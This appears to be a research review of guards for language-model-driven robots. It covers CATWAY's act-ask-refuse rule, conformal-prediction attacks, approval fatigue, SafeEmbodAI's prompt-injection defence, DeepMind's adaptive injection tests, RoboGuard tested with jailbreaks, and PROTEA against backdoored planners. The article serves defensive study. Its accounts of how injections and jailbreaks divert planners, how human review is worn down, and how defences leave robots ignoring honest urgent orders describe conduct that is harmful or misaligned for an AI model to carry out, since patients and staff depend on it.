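| 0.86, 0.05, 0.03, 0.06 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 3.59 | Ask |

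In the upper row, the loss from acting is 5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.74. Moving four percentage points from clear to unsafe raises that loss by 0.80 and the loss from asking by only 0.04.

A hospital can change the penalties without refitting anything. If it raises the penalty for acting on an unsafe order from 20 to 100, the threshold for acting rises from 18/19 to 98/99, and the robot asks in some cases where it would have acted before. The range in which it refuses stays the same.

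### Why ten votes are not enough

A guard that relies on the vote alone, without the ratings, can fail badly. On the calibration data, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. The vote therefore gives the guard little more information than a single answer would, and the guard has to decide how much to trust that answer.

A common method adds a small number ν to the count of every condition, so that conditions without votes keep some probability. After ten votes for "clear", that condition has probability (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each of the other three has ν/(10 + 4ν). The expected loss is 28ν/(10 + 4ν) for acting and 1 for asking, so the robot acts only if ν is below 5/12.

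Fitting ν to the household data put it slightly above that limit for two of the six model set-ups. With either of these, the vote-only guard carried out no clear instructions in any test. For Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes in the new robot settings were correct, but the guard asked a needless question each time. This fault removes most of the robot's usefulness without lowering any safety score. The ratings remove the all-or-nothing threshold, and CATWAY acted on 89% to 100% of the unanimous "clear" votes in the new robot settings.

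### Results at home and away

Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a reasoning step. Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions, then applied it unchanged to 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a production cell and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The comparison methods included a direct prompt for the planner to act, ask or refuse, a prompt that also states the loss matrix, and an unguarded planner that simply writes its plan.

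| Method | Answers per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| KnowNo's set rule, applied to the vote | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded planner | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The figures are mean losses per instruction, and lower is better. On household instructions, CATWAY's mean loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three single-answer methods, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons (three methods with six model set-ups). CATWAY was significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons on the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and never significantly worse. In each of those two settings, it won only two of six comparisons against the prompt that states the costs, and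 KnowNo's rule did about as well as CATWAY.

CATWAY's clear advantage is therefore on the kind of instruction it was fitted to. The household result may also somewhat overstate its performance. Derner picked CATWAY from 120 variants using only calibration data, but had already seen test results when defining those variants.

Eleven answers per decision are affordable with small models, since Derner's quarter of a million model calls cost about $41. Delay may matter more than cost on a moving robot, although a builder could request the answers in parallel. CATWAY-Lite needs two answers per decision and had a household loss of 0.325.

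CATWAY had a lower loss, but it also acted less often, carrying out 72% of the clear household instructions compared with 92% for the direct prompt. At that rate, a ward robot using CATWAY that received twenty equally clear orders a day would not carry out five or six of them.

### None of 142

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model set-ups. It refused in 849 of the 852 decisions and asked in the other three. This result is still compatible with a true rate of executing unsafe instructions of about 2%. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of no failures in 142 independent trials would be (1 − *r*)¹⁴², which is 5% when *r* is about 2.1%. The 852 decisions do not tighten this bound much, because they concern the same 142 instructions.

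The count is also little evidence of this guard's merit, because KnowNo's rule executed none either and the direct prompt executed one in 852. These planners were given the safety rules and only had to judge a text, whereas the planners in Nakao and Takemoto's patient room obeyed more than half of the harmful orders they received. Derner's unsafe instructions were also not disguised, and many of those from one source stated their harmful purpose. No robot moved, even in simulation, so the tests leave out errors of perception and movement. Larger models may behave differently.

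### Confidence when someone wants the robot to be sure

CATWAY is designed for reliability, and its tests measure how it handles orders much like those an honest user might give. An attacker chooses the inputs, so the exchangeability assumption does not hold. The calibrated probabilities have the same weakness, because the regression that determines how much to trust a unanimous vote was fitted to ordinary instructions.

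In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with false messages in which other models appeared to agree on a wrong answer. Coverage fell from the guaranteed 90% to 74%. Among the questions where the models had been least sure but coverage had still held, it fell from 87% to 47%.

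A deployer who monitored only average coverage could miss a targeted attack. When the false messages reached a tenth of the questions, chosen without knowledge of the right answers, overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%, but coverage on that tenth fell by 40 percentage points.

Hu and Su also tested a rule that, like KnowNo's, acts when only one option is left and otherwise asks a person. In cases where the messages had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the rule acted on the attacker's answer without asking 12% of the time with four models pooled. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model and the most confident before the attack. A confidence check can't catch these errors, because the attack also raised the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

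These experiments tested question answering, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for robots, but the same mechanism probably applies. CATWAY's ten votes and three ratings come from one planner that reads one text, so a passage that misleads the planner can shift them all together. Adding more models may not prevent this common-cause failure. Hu and Su's pool of four models lost more coverage in the vulnerable group than three of its four members did alone, because all four had read the same false messages.

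Calibrating on attacked data offers partial protection. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that this can keep coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how much coverage an attack can remove if the change to the input stays below a known size. Limits on the size of a change make sense for the pixels of an image but are hard to apply to language, where a single word can reverse the meaning of an order.

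When Hu and Su recalibrated on data that included the false messages, coverage returned to 90%. But the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%, so a hospital robot with that setting would ask about nearly everything.

An attacker may also aim only to lower the planner's confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, showed with older models that small changes to a prompt can lower a model's stated confidence and change its answers, and that most common defences do not help. With a guard like CATWAY, lower confidence makes the robot ask more questions, which reduces its availability.

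### The person who answers

Both designs rely on a person when the planner is uncertain. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the person to help faithfully. An attacker who gave the order will say yes if the robot asks them to confirm it.

Derner anticipated some of this by having the person who gave an unsafe order answer the robot's question by confirming the order and telling it to go ahead. CATWAY never carried out the order after this reply, while CATWAY-Lite did once. But CATWAY questioned an unsafe order only three times in 852 decisions, so the person rarely had a chance to insist. A scripted sentence is also mild pressure compared with the appeals to authority in Alt's tests.

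To measure this effect with the loss matrix, let *s* be the share of questioned unsafe orders that the robot still carries out. Asking about an unsafe order then has a loss of 1 for the question plus 20*s* for the possible harm. Derner's value of 2 corresponds to *s* = 1/20. If insistence worked half the time, the loss would be 11. For an order that can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should then refuse whenever the probability of "clear" is below 11/14, about 79%, up from 40% in the original matrix. It should act when that probability is above 90%, down from 94.7%, because asking now prevents less harm. Once *s* exceeds 0.7, asking is never the best choice for such an order, and the robot should act if the probability of "clear" is above 5/6 and refuse if it is below.

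If the robot sends its question to a member of staff, the attacker can't answer it, but *s* then depends on how carefully that person reads. The best figures come from software agents that request permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of such requests, a high rate that is expected because most requests are harmless. An Anthropic test described by the software blog Hyrax is more informative. In that test, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

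If nurses let through as many dangerous actions as those reviewers did, *s* would be about 0.86, and the questions would not be worth asking. Nurses may do better, because they can see the robot and the patient, and an order to block a doorway is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic also published its figures to support replacing human review with its own classifier. Still, the cause of the decline, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, is not specific to programming. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. Nurses on a busy ward would also see many familiar requests and often be short of time.

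The number of questions therefore affects security as well as convenience. Derner intends the guard to run before every action the robot takes. If a robot made twenty deliveries a day with twenty actions each, and the guard held up 28% of them, the household rate for clear instructions, staff would be interrupted more than a hundred times a day. The real number should be lower, since the steps of one errand are not independent, but it could easily reach the range in which Anthropic's reviewers had stopped paying attention. An attacker could also tire the staff with harmless questions before attacking.

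The content of a question matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about software agents and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A nurse who sees only "open drawer 3?" cannot tell that the robot will then give the contents to a visitor.

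Asking about a whole plan avoids some of this. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. The gap may partly reflect that plans often need changes, but it also suggests that people read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another remedy, letting the agent act freely within fixed limits and ask only before going beyond them. Anthropic reports that this cut requests by 84%. For a robot, the limits might be a set of rooms, a maximum speed and a list of objects it may carry, and they work only if someone sets them correctly.

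The robot also has to put its question to someone authorised to answer it. CATWAY treats orders from unauthorised people as unsafe, but in the tests the planner received the speaker's identity as a line of text. A deployed robot has to identify the speaker itself, which is the problem AuthGuard-R addresses.

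## The University of Western Australia robot: one framework against errors and attacks

CATWAY measures the planner's uncertainty about an order. A team at the University of Western Australia instead changed the text and history given to the planner and added a check on each movement it proposes. *SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) described this design for a simulated wheeled robot, and in September 2025 the team published an extended version with tests on a physical one. The later version uses "reliability" to cover both safety and security, a much wider sense than doing the task correctly.

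The robot has 100 seconds to find a red can in a room and drive up to it. Its planner is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. At each step the planner receives a camera picture, a map drawn from a laser scanner's distance readings, and a line of text from the human operator. It replies with its interpretation of each input and one or more movements, each either a straight move or a turn.

### A warning, a memory and a distance rule

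The planner's prompt contains a standing warning that the operator's text may come from an attacker, with instructions to analyse the text and put the planner's own task first if the two conflict. In the tests of attack detection, the planner also has to state whether the text is an attack.

GPT-4o retains nothing between calls, so the software keeps a memory of each command and its result and adds the latest entry to the next prompt. If someone falsely tells the robot that its last move failed, the planner can check that claim against the entry. But the planner sees only that one entry, so the memory offers little help if the robot saw the can three moves ago and has since turned away.

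The distance rule is the only part outside the planner, and so the only guard in the strict sense. Let *d* be the length of a proposed straight move, *m* the safety margin, and *l*(θ) the scanner's reading in direction θ. The robot may move only if

*l*(θ) − *d* ≥ *m* for every direction θ in a cone around its heading.

For a move of 600 mm with a margin of 250 mm, every reading in the cone must be at least 850 mm. A single reading of 840 mm blocks the move, because only 240 mm would remain. The planner then receives the error and can propose something else, such as a 500 mm move, which requires readings of at least 750 mm. After three failed retries, the system abandons the mission.

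This rule works the same way whether a bad move comes from a poor distance estimate or from a hostile order to drive into a wall. It is a clear case of mutual reinforcement, since one check serves both safety and security.

### What the distance rule lets through

The rule uses the same scan that the planner received, so the scan is several seconds old by the time the planner replies. With the defence on, replies took 6.6 seconds on average under one kind of attack. Suppose a trolley is 900 mm away and rolling towards the robot at 100 mm per second. The scan passes the 850 mm test, but when the reply arrives 6.6 seconds later, the trolley is 240 mm away and the robot sets off on a 600 mm move.

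Retries make this worse because, as the algorithm is written in *SafeEmbodAI*, a retry reuses the sensor data from the failed attempt. A move accepted on the third retry would follow four replies, so its scan could be about 26 seconds old. A new scan just before the robot moves would remove most of the delay. An ordinary obstacle sensor that can stop the robot during the move would remove much of the remaining risk, and Zhang and colleagues note that conventional robots already have such sensors.

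The geometry is also rough. If the cone is wide enough to include an object 800 mm away and 30 degrees to one side, the rule blocks a 600 mm move, even though the robot would still be more than 400 mm from the object afterward. A narrow cone can miss an object in the robot's path. If it extends only 20 degrees to each side, a robot 400 mm wide can hit an object that is 400 mm away at 25 degrees. Taken literally, the formula also compares a reverse move with the readings in front of the robot.

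The team exempts turns because it treats them as always safe. This is reasonable for a small round robot, but less so for one with an outstretched arm. The exemption also matters for security, because an attacker can make the robot miss the can with just a turn. Huang and colleagues point out that such filters prevent local collisions but do not address errors of intent. Catching those errors requires checking the whole plan, which RoboGuard and PROTEA attempt to do.

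An attacker can also exploit the retry limit. If a hostile order makes the planner propose the same blocked move four times, the mission ends, which is a loss of availability even though nobody is hurt.

### A score for unfinished missions

GPT-4o often failed to find the can even when nobody interfered, so the team used a measure that gives partial credit, the Mission Oriented Exploration Rate. It is the average score across missions. A completed mission scores 1. A mission that runs out of time scores 0.6 × *s*/*S*, where *s* is the number of steps the robot took and *S* is the average number of steps in missions that use the full time. An interrupted mission scores 0.3 × *s*/*S*.

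In the first of three example missions with *S* = 20, the robot reaches the can and scores 1. In the second, it explores for all 20 steps without reaching the can and scores 0.6. In the third, it crashes after 10 steps and scores 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.15. The mission score is (1 + 0.6 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.58.

This score has some odd properties. A robot that wandered harmlessly until time ran out, without finding the can, would get about 0.6. A robot that crashes at step 18 gets nine times the credit of one that crashes at step 2. A mission that the system abandons after three retries counts as interrupted, just as a collision does, although in a hospital an abandoned mission leaves a robot standing in the corridor and a collision may knock a patient down. Because the score combines availability with safety, a builder can't tell from it which of the two improved.

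### Four rooms, with and without an attacker

In *SafeEmbodAI*, Zhang and colleagues compared the full framework with the planner alone in four kinds of room. The obstacles were stationary footballs and other small robots that moved. In the tests with attacks, half of the operator's instructions were hostile.

| Room | No attack, bare planner | No attack, framework | Attack, bare planner | Attack, framework |
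|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Static obstacles | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The two columns without an attack are the best evidence that some of the framework's security measures, or measures included with them, also make the robot better at its ordinary task. With moving obstacles and no attack, the mission score more than doubled.

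Zhang and colleagues also conclude that attacks reduce the protected robot's performance less than the bare robot's. As a share of the score without an attack, the protected robot's loss was smaller in three of the rooms. It was larger in the room with moving obstacles, where the framework had helped most without an attack. There, the attack removed 59% of the protected robot's score and 29% of the bare robot's. In points, the protected robot lost less only in the room with static obstacles.

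Protection required more time and computing. In the empty room without an attack, the protected robot needed 9 steps instead of 7 to reach the can and used 37% more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.

### Overt and goal-diverting injections

Another experiment tested two kinds of hostile instruction in one fixed room. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reported it first, and the 2025 version includes it. Overt injections are plainly dangerous requests, while goal-diverting injections sound like sensible advice but conflict with the mission. The team made 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the instructions hostile and averaged the results, giving more weight to the higher rates.

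| | Overt, no defence | Overt, defence | Goal-diverting, no defence | Goal-diverting, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Reply time (seconds) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

Without an attack or a defence, the robot scored 0.50 and replied in 4.7 seconds. The defence restored that score under overt injections but recovered less than half of the loss under goal-diverting ones. It lengthened replies by 18% and 28%, so the distance rule relies on an older scan.

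Recall is the share of hostile instructions that the planner flagged as attacks. Even with the defence, the planner missed about seven in ten. For overt injections, recall rose only from 0.25 to 0.30 while the mission score more than doubled, so better flagging can hardly be the main reason for the recovery. Perhaps the warning led the planner to ignore many instructions it never flagged.

Precision is the share of flagged instructions that really were hostile. The high values, above 0.9, partly reflect how common attacks were in the tests. In one condition, which has 40% of the weight in the average, every instruction is hostile, so false alarms are impossible and precision is automatically perfect. Even the other conditions have far more attacks than a hospital would.

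If half the instructions are hostile, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 mean that the planner wrongly flags 0.3 × 0.1/0.9, or about 3.3%, of the harmless instructions. If only one instruction in a thousand were hostile and the error rates stayed the same, the planner would correctly flag 30 out of 100,000 instructions and wrongly flag about 3,330, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

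### How the missions ended

A mission score of 0.23 could mean that a few missions succeeded, or that none did and the robot merely survived longer. The 2025 version recalculates the scores with nine pairs of weights in place of 0.6 and 0.3. A completed mission counts as 1 whatever the weights, but the credit for other missions changes with them. Fitting a linear formula to the nine scores therefore gives an estimate of how often each of the three outcomes occurred.

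| Injection | Defence | Reached the can | Ran out of time | Crashed or gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | No | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Overt | Yes | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Goal-diverting | No | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Goal-diverting | Yes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

These are rough estimates, rounded to the nearest ten points. The published scores have only two decimals, so a few missions may have succeeded where the table shows zero. Like the original average, the estimates emphasize heavy attacks. They also assume that missions which ran out of time took about the usual number of steps.

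The team writes that the defence restores functionality under goal-diverting injections, but by this estimate the robot still almost never reached the can. The score rose because missions lasted longer or ended without an accident. That is some gain in safety, but a hospital would still not get its medicine delivered. Against overt injections, the defence enabled the robot to complete the task in about three missions out of ten.

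### The laboratory robot

The team repeated part of this experiment in a laboratory with a Pioneer, a wheeled research robot, using foam blocks as obstacles and a yellow recycling bin as the target. The defence raised the mission score from 0.36 to 0.50 under overt injections and from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal-diverting injections. It increased reply times by only about 1%.

The gains are smaller than in simulation. The team attributes this to the complexity and noise of the physical world, but the physical robot did as well as the simulated one or better in all four conditions, and the gap was widest without the defence (0.36 against 0.22, and 0.25 against 0.13). A more likely explanation is that the laboratory was easier, since it had a single static map, whereas the simulated room also contained a moving robot. The laboratory runs show that the defence works outside a simulator, but they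 leave out moving obstacles, which the distance rule handles worst.

### Where 325% and 30.8% come from

The 2025 version reports an improvement of up to 325% in the four rooms and 30.8% in the experiment with two kinds of injection. Neither figure measures a change in how often the robot succeeds. But in their survey of the field, Huang and colleagues describe the 30.8% as an increase in task success under injection attacks, and other readers will probably make the same mistake.

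In their study of prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues show how they calculated the 30.8%. Precision improved by 51.9%, recall by 28.1%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 31.4%, for a mean of 37.1%. The mission score improved by 99.9%, from which they subtract 2.9% for extra tokens and 23.9% for slower replies, then divide by three to get 24.4%. The 30.8% is the average of 37.1% and 24.4%. This method counts precision and recall twice, through the F1 score, and lets each percentage point of added reply time cancel a percentage point of improvement in the mission score. The 30.8% alone also doesn't show that the mission score doubled.

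The improvement in detecting goal-diverting injections also has no defined percentage, because the planner flagged none of them without the defence. The published averages can be reproduced to within two points by treating the new value as the improvement, so that a rise in recall from 0 to 0.32 counts as 32%. The team may have done this, but the choice is arbitrary, and with a baseline of 0.01 the same recall would have counted as an improvement of about 3,100%.

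Small baselines inflate the 325%. In the room with static obstacles, the share of steps in which the planner detected an attack rose from 0.02 to 0.35, a relative increase of 1,650%. The mission score rose by 281%, and there was a 28% fall in the share of steps in which the robot had lost sight of the can. These three improvements average 653%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the detection rate, because it started close to zero. In three of the four rooms, the bare planner completed no missions under attack, so the framework's resource use per completed mission has no baseline for comparison. The 2025 version describes these missing values as zeros.

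The separate scores are more useful than either headline figure because they show a large benefit against overt injections, a small one against goal-diverting injections, and a real improvement when there is no attack.

### Which part served which goal

The published comparisons have only two settings, defence on and defence off, so they don't show what the warning, the memory and the distance rule each contribute. To find out, the team would have to test all eight on/off combinations of the three parts, each without an attack and with each kind of injection.

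The accounts also differ on what "off" means. In the 2024 study of prompt injection, the memory and the distance rule belong to the basic robot and stay on throughout, so the defence consists only of the warning and the request to label attacks. The 2025 version reports the same 30.8% for what appears to be the same experiment, but describes the undefended robot as having no warning, memory or distance rule. The earlier description seems more credible, partly because the 2025 version itself describes the laboratory runs as a comparison with and without the warning.

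If the earlier description is correct, the warning and the labelling account for the rise from 0.22 to 0.50 under overt injections. The gains in the four rooms without an attack probably owe more to the memory and the distance rule, because there was no attacker for the warning to guard against. On this reading, the framework is more a combination of one security measure and two reliability measures than a single mechanism for both goals. The distance rule can still prevent crashes caused by errors or attacks, but nobody has measured how many attacks it stopped.

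It is unclear whether the memory helps or harms security. It could expose a false claim about the previous step, but it could also preserve the effect of an attack, because a movement the planner chose in response to a hostile instruction enters the record like any other command. The team acknowledges that an outdated memory may cause unintended behaviour when the surroundings change.

### How far a warning can protect

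A warning is the easiest defence against prompt injection to add, since it takes a sentence or two and no new software. Its effectiveness varies widely. The Self-Reminder prompt, which targets harmful orders rather than injections, barely lowered the violation rates of the worst models in Nakao and Takemoto's patient-room test.

The most careful test, Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), used an office assistant rather than a robot. The researchers planted hostile text in a calendar entry to make the assistant disclose a passport number, and they compared two sets of defensive instructions. The first set, placed before the untrusted text, explained such attacks and gave examples, but it helped only marginally. A warning placed after the untrusted text, just before the model answered, was much more successful.

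DeepMind also used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the text against the defended model. The strongest of these succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 100% of cases without the warning and 10.8% with it. For Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections, the success rate was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it. In that scenario, the warning in the prompt reduced the success rate more than the training did.

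*MINE* (2026) reports a far worse result for prompts of this kind. When a model answered questions about documents and the attacker knew how the paper's own filter worked, two defences that rely on the prompt's wording let through 61% and 80% of injections, and more than 97% in long documents. A hospital robot's prompt could also become long if it described every room and person on the ward.

Part of the difference may come from how specific the warnings are. DeepMind's warning prohibited one action, disclosing private information, while the Western Australian one requires the planner to judge whether any given instruction conflicts with its task. A specific ban leaves less to interpret, but DeepMind's researchers concede that it also blocks people with a good reason to request that action. They add that their warning is probably fitted too closely to the simple test and may do worse against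 attacks that take several steps.

The Western Australian warning was tested under easier conditions. The tests used two fixed kinds of injection, and no attacker revised the injected text in response to the warning. The team tried the warning in different parts of the prompt and kept the arrangement that worked best with GPT-4o. A newer planner might respond better, though not necessarily. DeepMind found that successive versions of Gemini became much more capable without becoming similarly more resistant to injections, and that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

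The experiment's mission was also written into the prompt in advance and never changed, which is true of few real robots. The planner could therefore always compare the operator's text with a trusted goal, and a robot that ignored everything the operator said could have earned a perfect score. In a hospital, the operator's text sets the mission. When a nurse tells the robot to leave bed 4 and go to bed 6 first, the order conflicts with the current task just as a goal-diverting injection does, and the wording alone may not reveal the difference. The planner would need to know who is speaking and whether that person may change the task, and a warning doesn't provide that information.

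### When the defence is too cautious

The team acknowledges this risk in the 2025 version, which says that the defence may cause false positives or make the robot so cautious that it performs worse in low-risk settings. The defence may overreact to harmless variations in phrasing, especially when an instruction is ambiguous. It may also fail silently, so that the robot disregards a hostile instruction without reporting it and staff never learn of the attempt. The researchers saw such cases in isolated trials and left them out of their main figures.

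Other defences have the same weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models trained to resist prompt attacks refuse some harmless requests because of superficial features of the text. Although the paper studied training rather than warnings, a planner told to suspect its operator could plausibly react to the same features.

At the 3.3% rate estimated above, a ward robot that received twenty harmless instructions a day would wrongly flag about two as suspicious every three days. That may be tolerable if the only result is a late water jug. But if the planner has learned to treat any speaker as untrustworthy, it may also disregard someone who shouts that a patient has fallen in the robot's path.

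The mission score could not reflect most of these errors, because ignoring an honest instruction did not lower it. A fairer test would include operators who change their minds, correct the robot or give an urgent order in unusual words, and would count how often the defended robot still does what they ask.

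## RoboGuard and PROTEA: checking each plan before the robot moves

The Western Australian distance rule checks one movement at a time, so it can't detect a series of permitted movements that together carry out a harmful task. Two other guards check the whole plan. RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, turns written safety rules into logical formulas, and a conventional program checks the plan against them. PROTEA, from Binghamton University, uses a language model to judge the plan one step at a time. Both can stop a harmful plan whether it results from a planner mistake or an attack. But each relies on a language model, which may miss the same dangers as the planner.

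### From a written rule to a formula

RoboGuard starts from general rules and works out what they mean in the robot's current surroundings, because a fixed list of forbidden places, though easy to enforce, rarely suits every situation. For example, a delivery robot should avoid a construction site, but a disaster-response robot may have to enter it (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

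Before deployment, the builder writes the rules in ordinary language, such as not harming people and not blocking exits, and describes the actions the robot can take. While the robot is working, RoboGuard receives the robot's world model, a graph of regions and objects. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from there. The "root-of-trust" model, a language model separate from the planner, reads the rules, the actions and the graph, reasons about the scene in writing, and then produces the formulas.

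This model never receives the user's words, so an order that causes the planner to produce a dangerous plan cannot directly change RoboGuard's formulas. The Western Australian warning, by contrast, is in the same prompt as the text it warns about.

A conventional program then translates the planner's steps into the same logical notation and checks them against the formulas. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program builds a substitute that obeys the formulas and keeps as much of the original plan as possible.

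### Two rooms and a person

RoboGuard writes its formulas in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment, now or later", and ¬ means "not".

Suppose a robot pulling a heavy trolley is in room 1 and a patient is lying on the floor of room 2. The written rule is not to harm people. The root-of-trust model might reason that the trolley could hit the patient, and write

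G ¬room2,

which means that the robot is never in room 2. Software converts this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan step by step and is always in one of a few states. Two states are enough here, "no violation" and "violation". The automaton starts in "no violation" and stays there while the robot is anywhere else. It switches permanently to "violation" when a step takes the robot into room 2.

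Suppose the planner proposes to check the cupboard in room 1, go to room 2, then return to room 1 and check the window. The automaton reaches "violation" at the visit to room 2, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. The program then looks for a sequence that never reaches "violation" and stays as close as possible to the original plan. Here, it can keep the cupboard and window checks and drop the visit to room 2.

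More complicated rules combine the operators. A robot may drive through a fire exit but shouldn't park there, and G ¬exit would forbid both. The formula G F ¬exit requires that, at every moment, the robot is out of the exit or will be out of it later. If the software assumes the robot stays forever where its plan ends, the formula rejects only plans that end in the exit. But the formula has no time limit, so it would let the robot stand in the exit for an hour before moving on.

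A robot that never moves would also satisfy G ¬room2, so RoboGuard has to preserve as much of the original plan as it can.

### What the theorem leaves open

The RoboGuard paper includes a theorem that the plan the guard returns satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. This is because the returned plan is either the planner's own, which the automaton has accepted, or a substitute that the program built to satisfy the same formulas. The theorem holds only if some plan can satisfy the formulas, so they can't contradict one another.

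The theorem guarantees that approved plans satisfy the formulas, but the patient is safe only if the formulas also express the written rules correctly and the world model matches the real room. A language model can easily make a small mistake when translating the rules. For example, it could write F ¬room2, which differs from the correct formula by one letter but only requires the robot to be outside room 2 at some moment. A robot in room 1 satisfies this formula before it moves. The automaton could then approve a plan to drive the trolley into room 2 without contradicting the theorem.

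A wrong formula can also block harmless plans. Suppose the rule is to look into room 2 before entering, and the model writes that the robot must stay out *until* it has looked. The standard definition of "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually, so a plan that never goes near room 2 would fail because the robot never looks into it.

In an independent test of RoboGuard, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found that the formulas can be incomplete or incorrect when a long instruction mixes safe and dangerous tasks (*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*). In one example, RoboGuard allowed a robot to leave an oven on with its door open. The root-of-trust model writes the formulas in a single pass, and nothing checks them before the automaton applies them.

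Taheri and colleagues were promoting their own rival design, RuleGraph, so their choice of tests may favour it, but their diagnosis is what one would expect from the theorem. RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. It first makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, then merges these plans in stages, checking the result each time. On 97 long mixed instructions, no attack succeeded and the robot completed 84% of the tasks. However, a language model decides whether each plan obeys the rules, so RuleGraph has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem. RuleGraph doesn't give that model the planner's explanation, so a persuasive justification can't make an unsafe plan look acceptable.

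### The RoboGuard trials

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot with software that maps the objects and regions around it. GPT-4o was both the planner and the root-of-trust model. The harmful requests included orders to hurt people and block emergency exits. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, so that the planner would reliably produce harmful plans.

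The robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without the guard and under 2.5% with it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), the project page for the journal version, gives a slightly weaker result of under 3%. The team reports that RoboGuard did not reduce performance on safe plans and that it also withstood attacks adapted to it. The guard did much better when the root-of-trust model reasoned in writing before producing formulas, which makes sense if most errors arise in the formulas.

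RoboGuard needs little computation, because writing the formulas takes one call to a language model and running the automaton takes none. The formulas don't depend on the user's order, so a builder could have them written before the user gives one. They do depend on the scene, so RoboGuard runs continuously in the robot's control loop to account for changes such as a patient walking into an empty room.

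RoboGuard performed much worse in the tests reported in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It never intervened on 82% of harmful instructions, and 24% ended in the harmful outcome.

RoboGuard also depends on a map with the right people and objects in it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from some of the same designers, which infers safety rules directly from camera images, without a map prepared in advance. CORE's guarantees are probabilistic and allow for errors in perception. Working without a prepared map makes CORE more useful in unfamiliar buildings, but its rules depend directly on what the camera captures.

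Formulas about people and exits will not catch an order to give a visitor someone else's medicine, because the movements are harmless and the problem is permission. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this gap.

### PROTEA's step-by-step judge

Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROTEA* that guards based on logic need carefully written rules and knowledge of the setting, which builders often lack. PROTEA instead uses a language model to judge each plan. One threat it is designed for is a planner that someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger makes it behave harmfully. PROTEA doesn't have to find the trigger, because it judges the resulting plan, and it treats accidental planning errors the same way.

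Harm can be hard to see in a long plan. A robot might put medicine in a box, do several ordinary chores, and later throw the box away, though no single step looks wrong by itself. A real household also contains many objects irrelevant to the plan, which make the scene description longer and more distracting.

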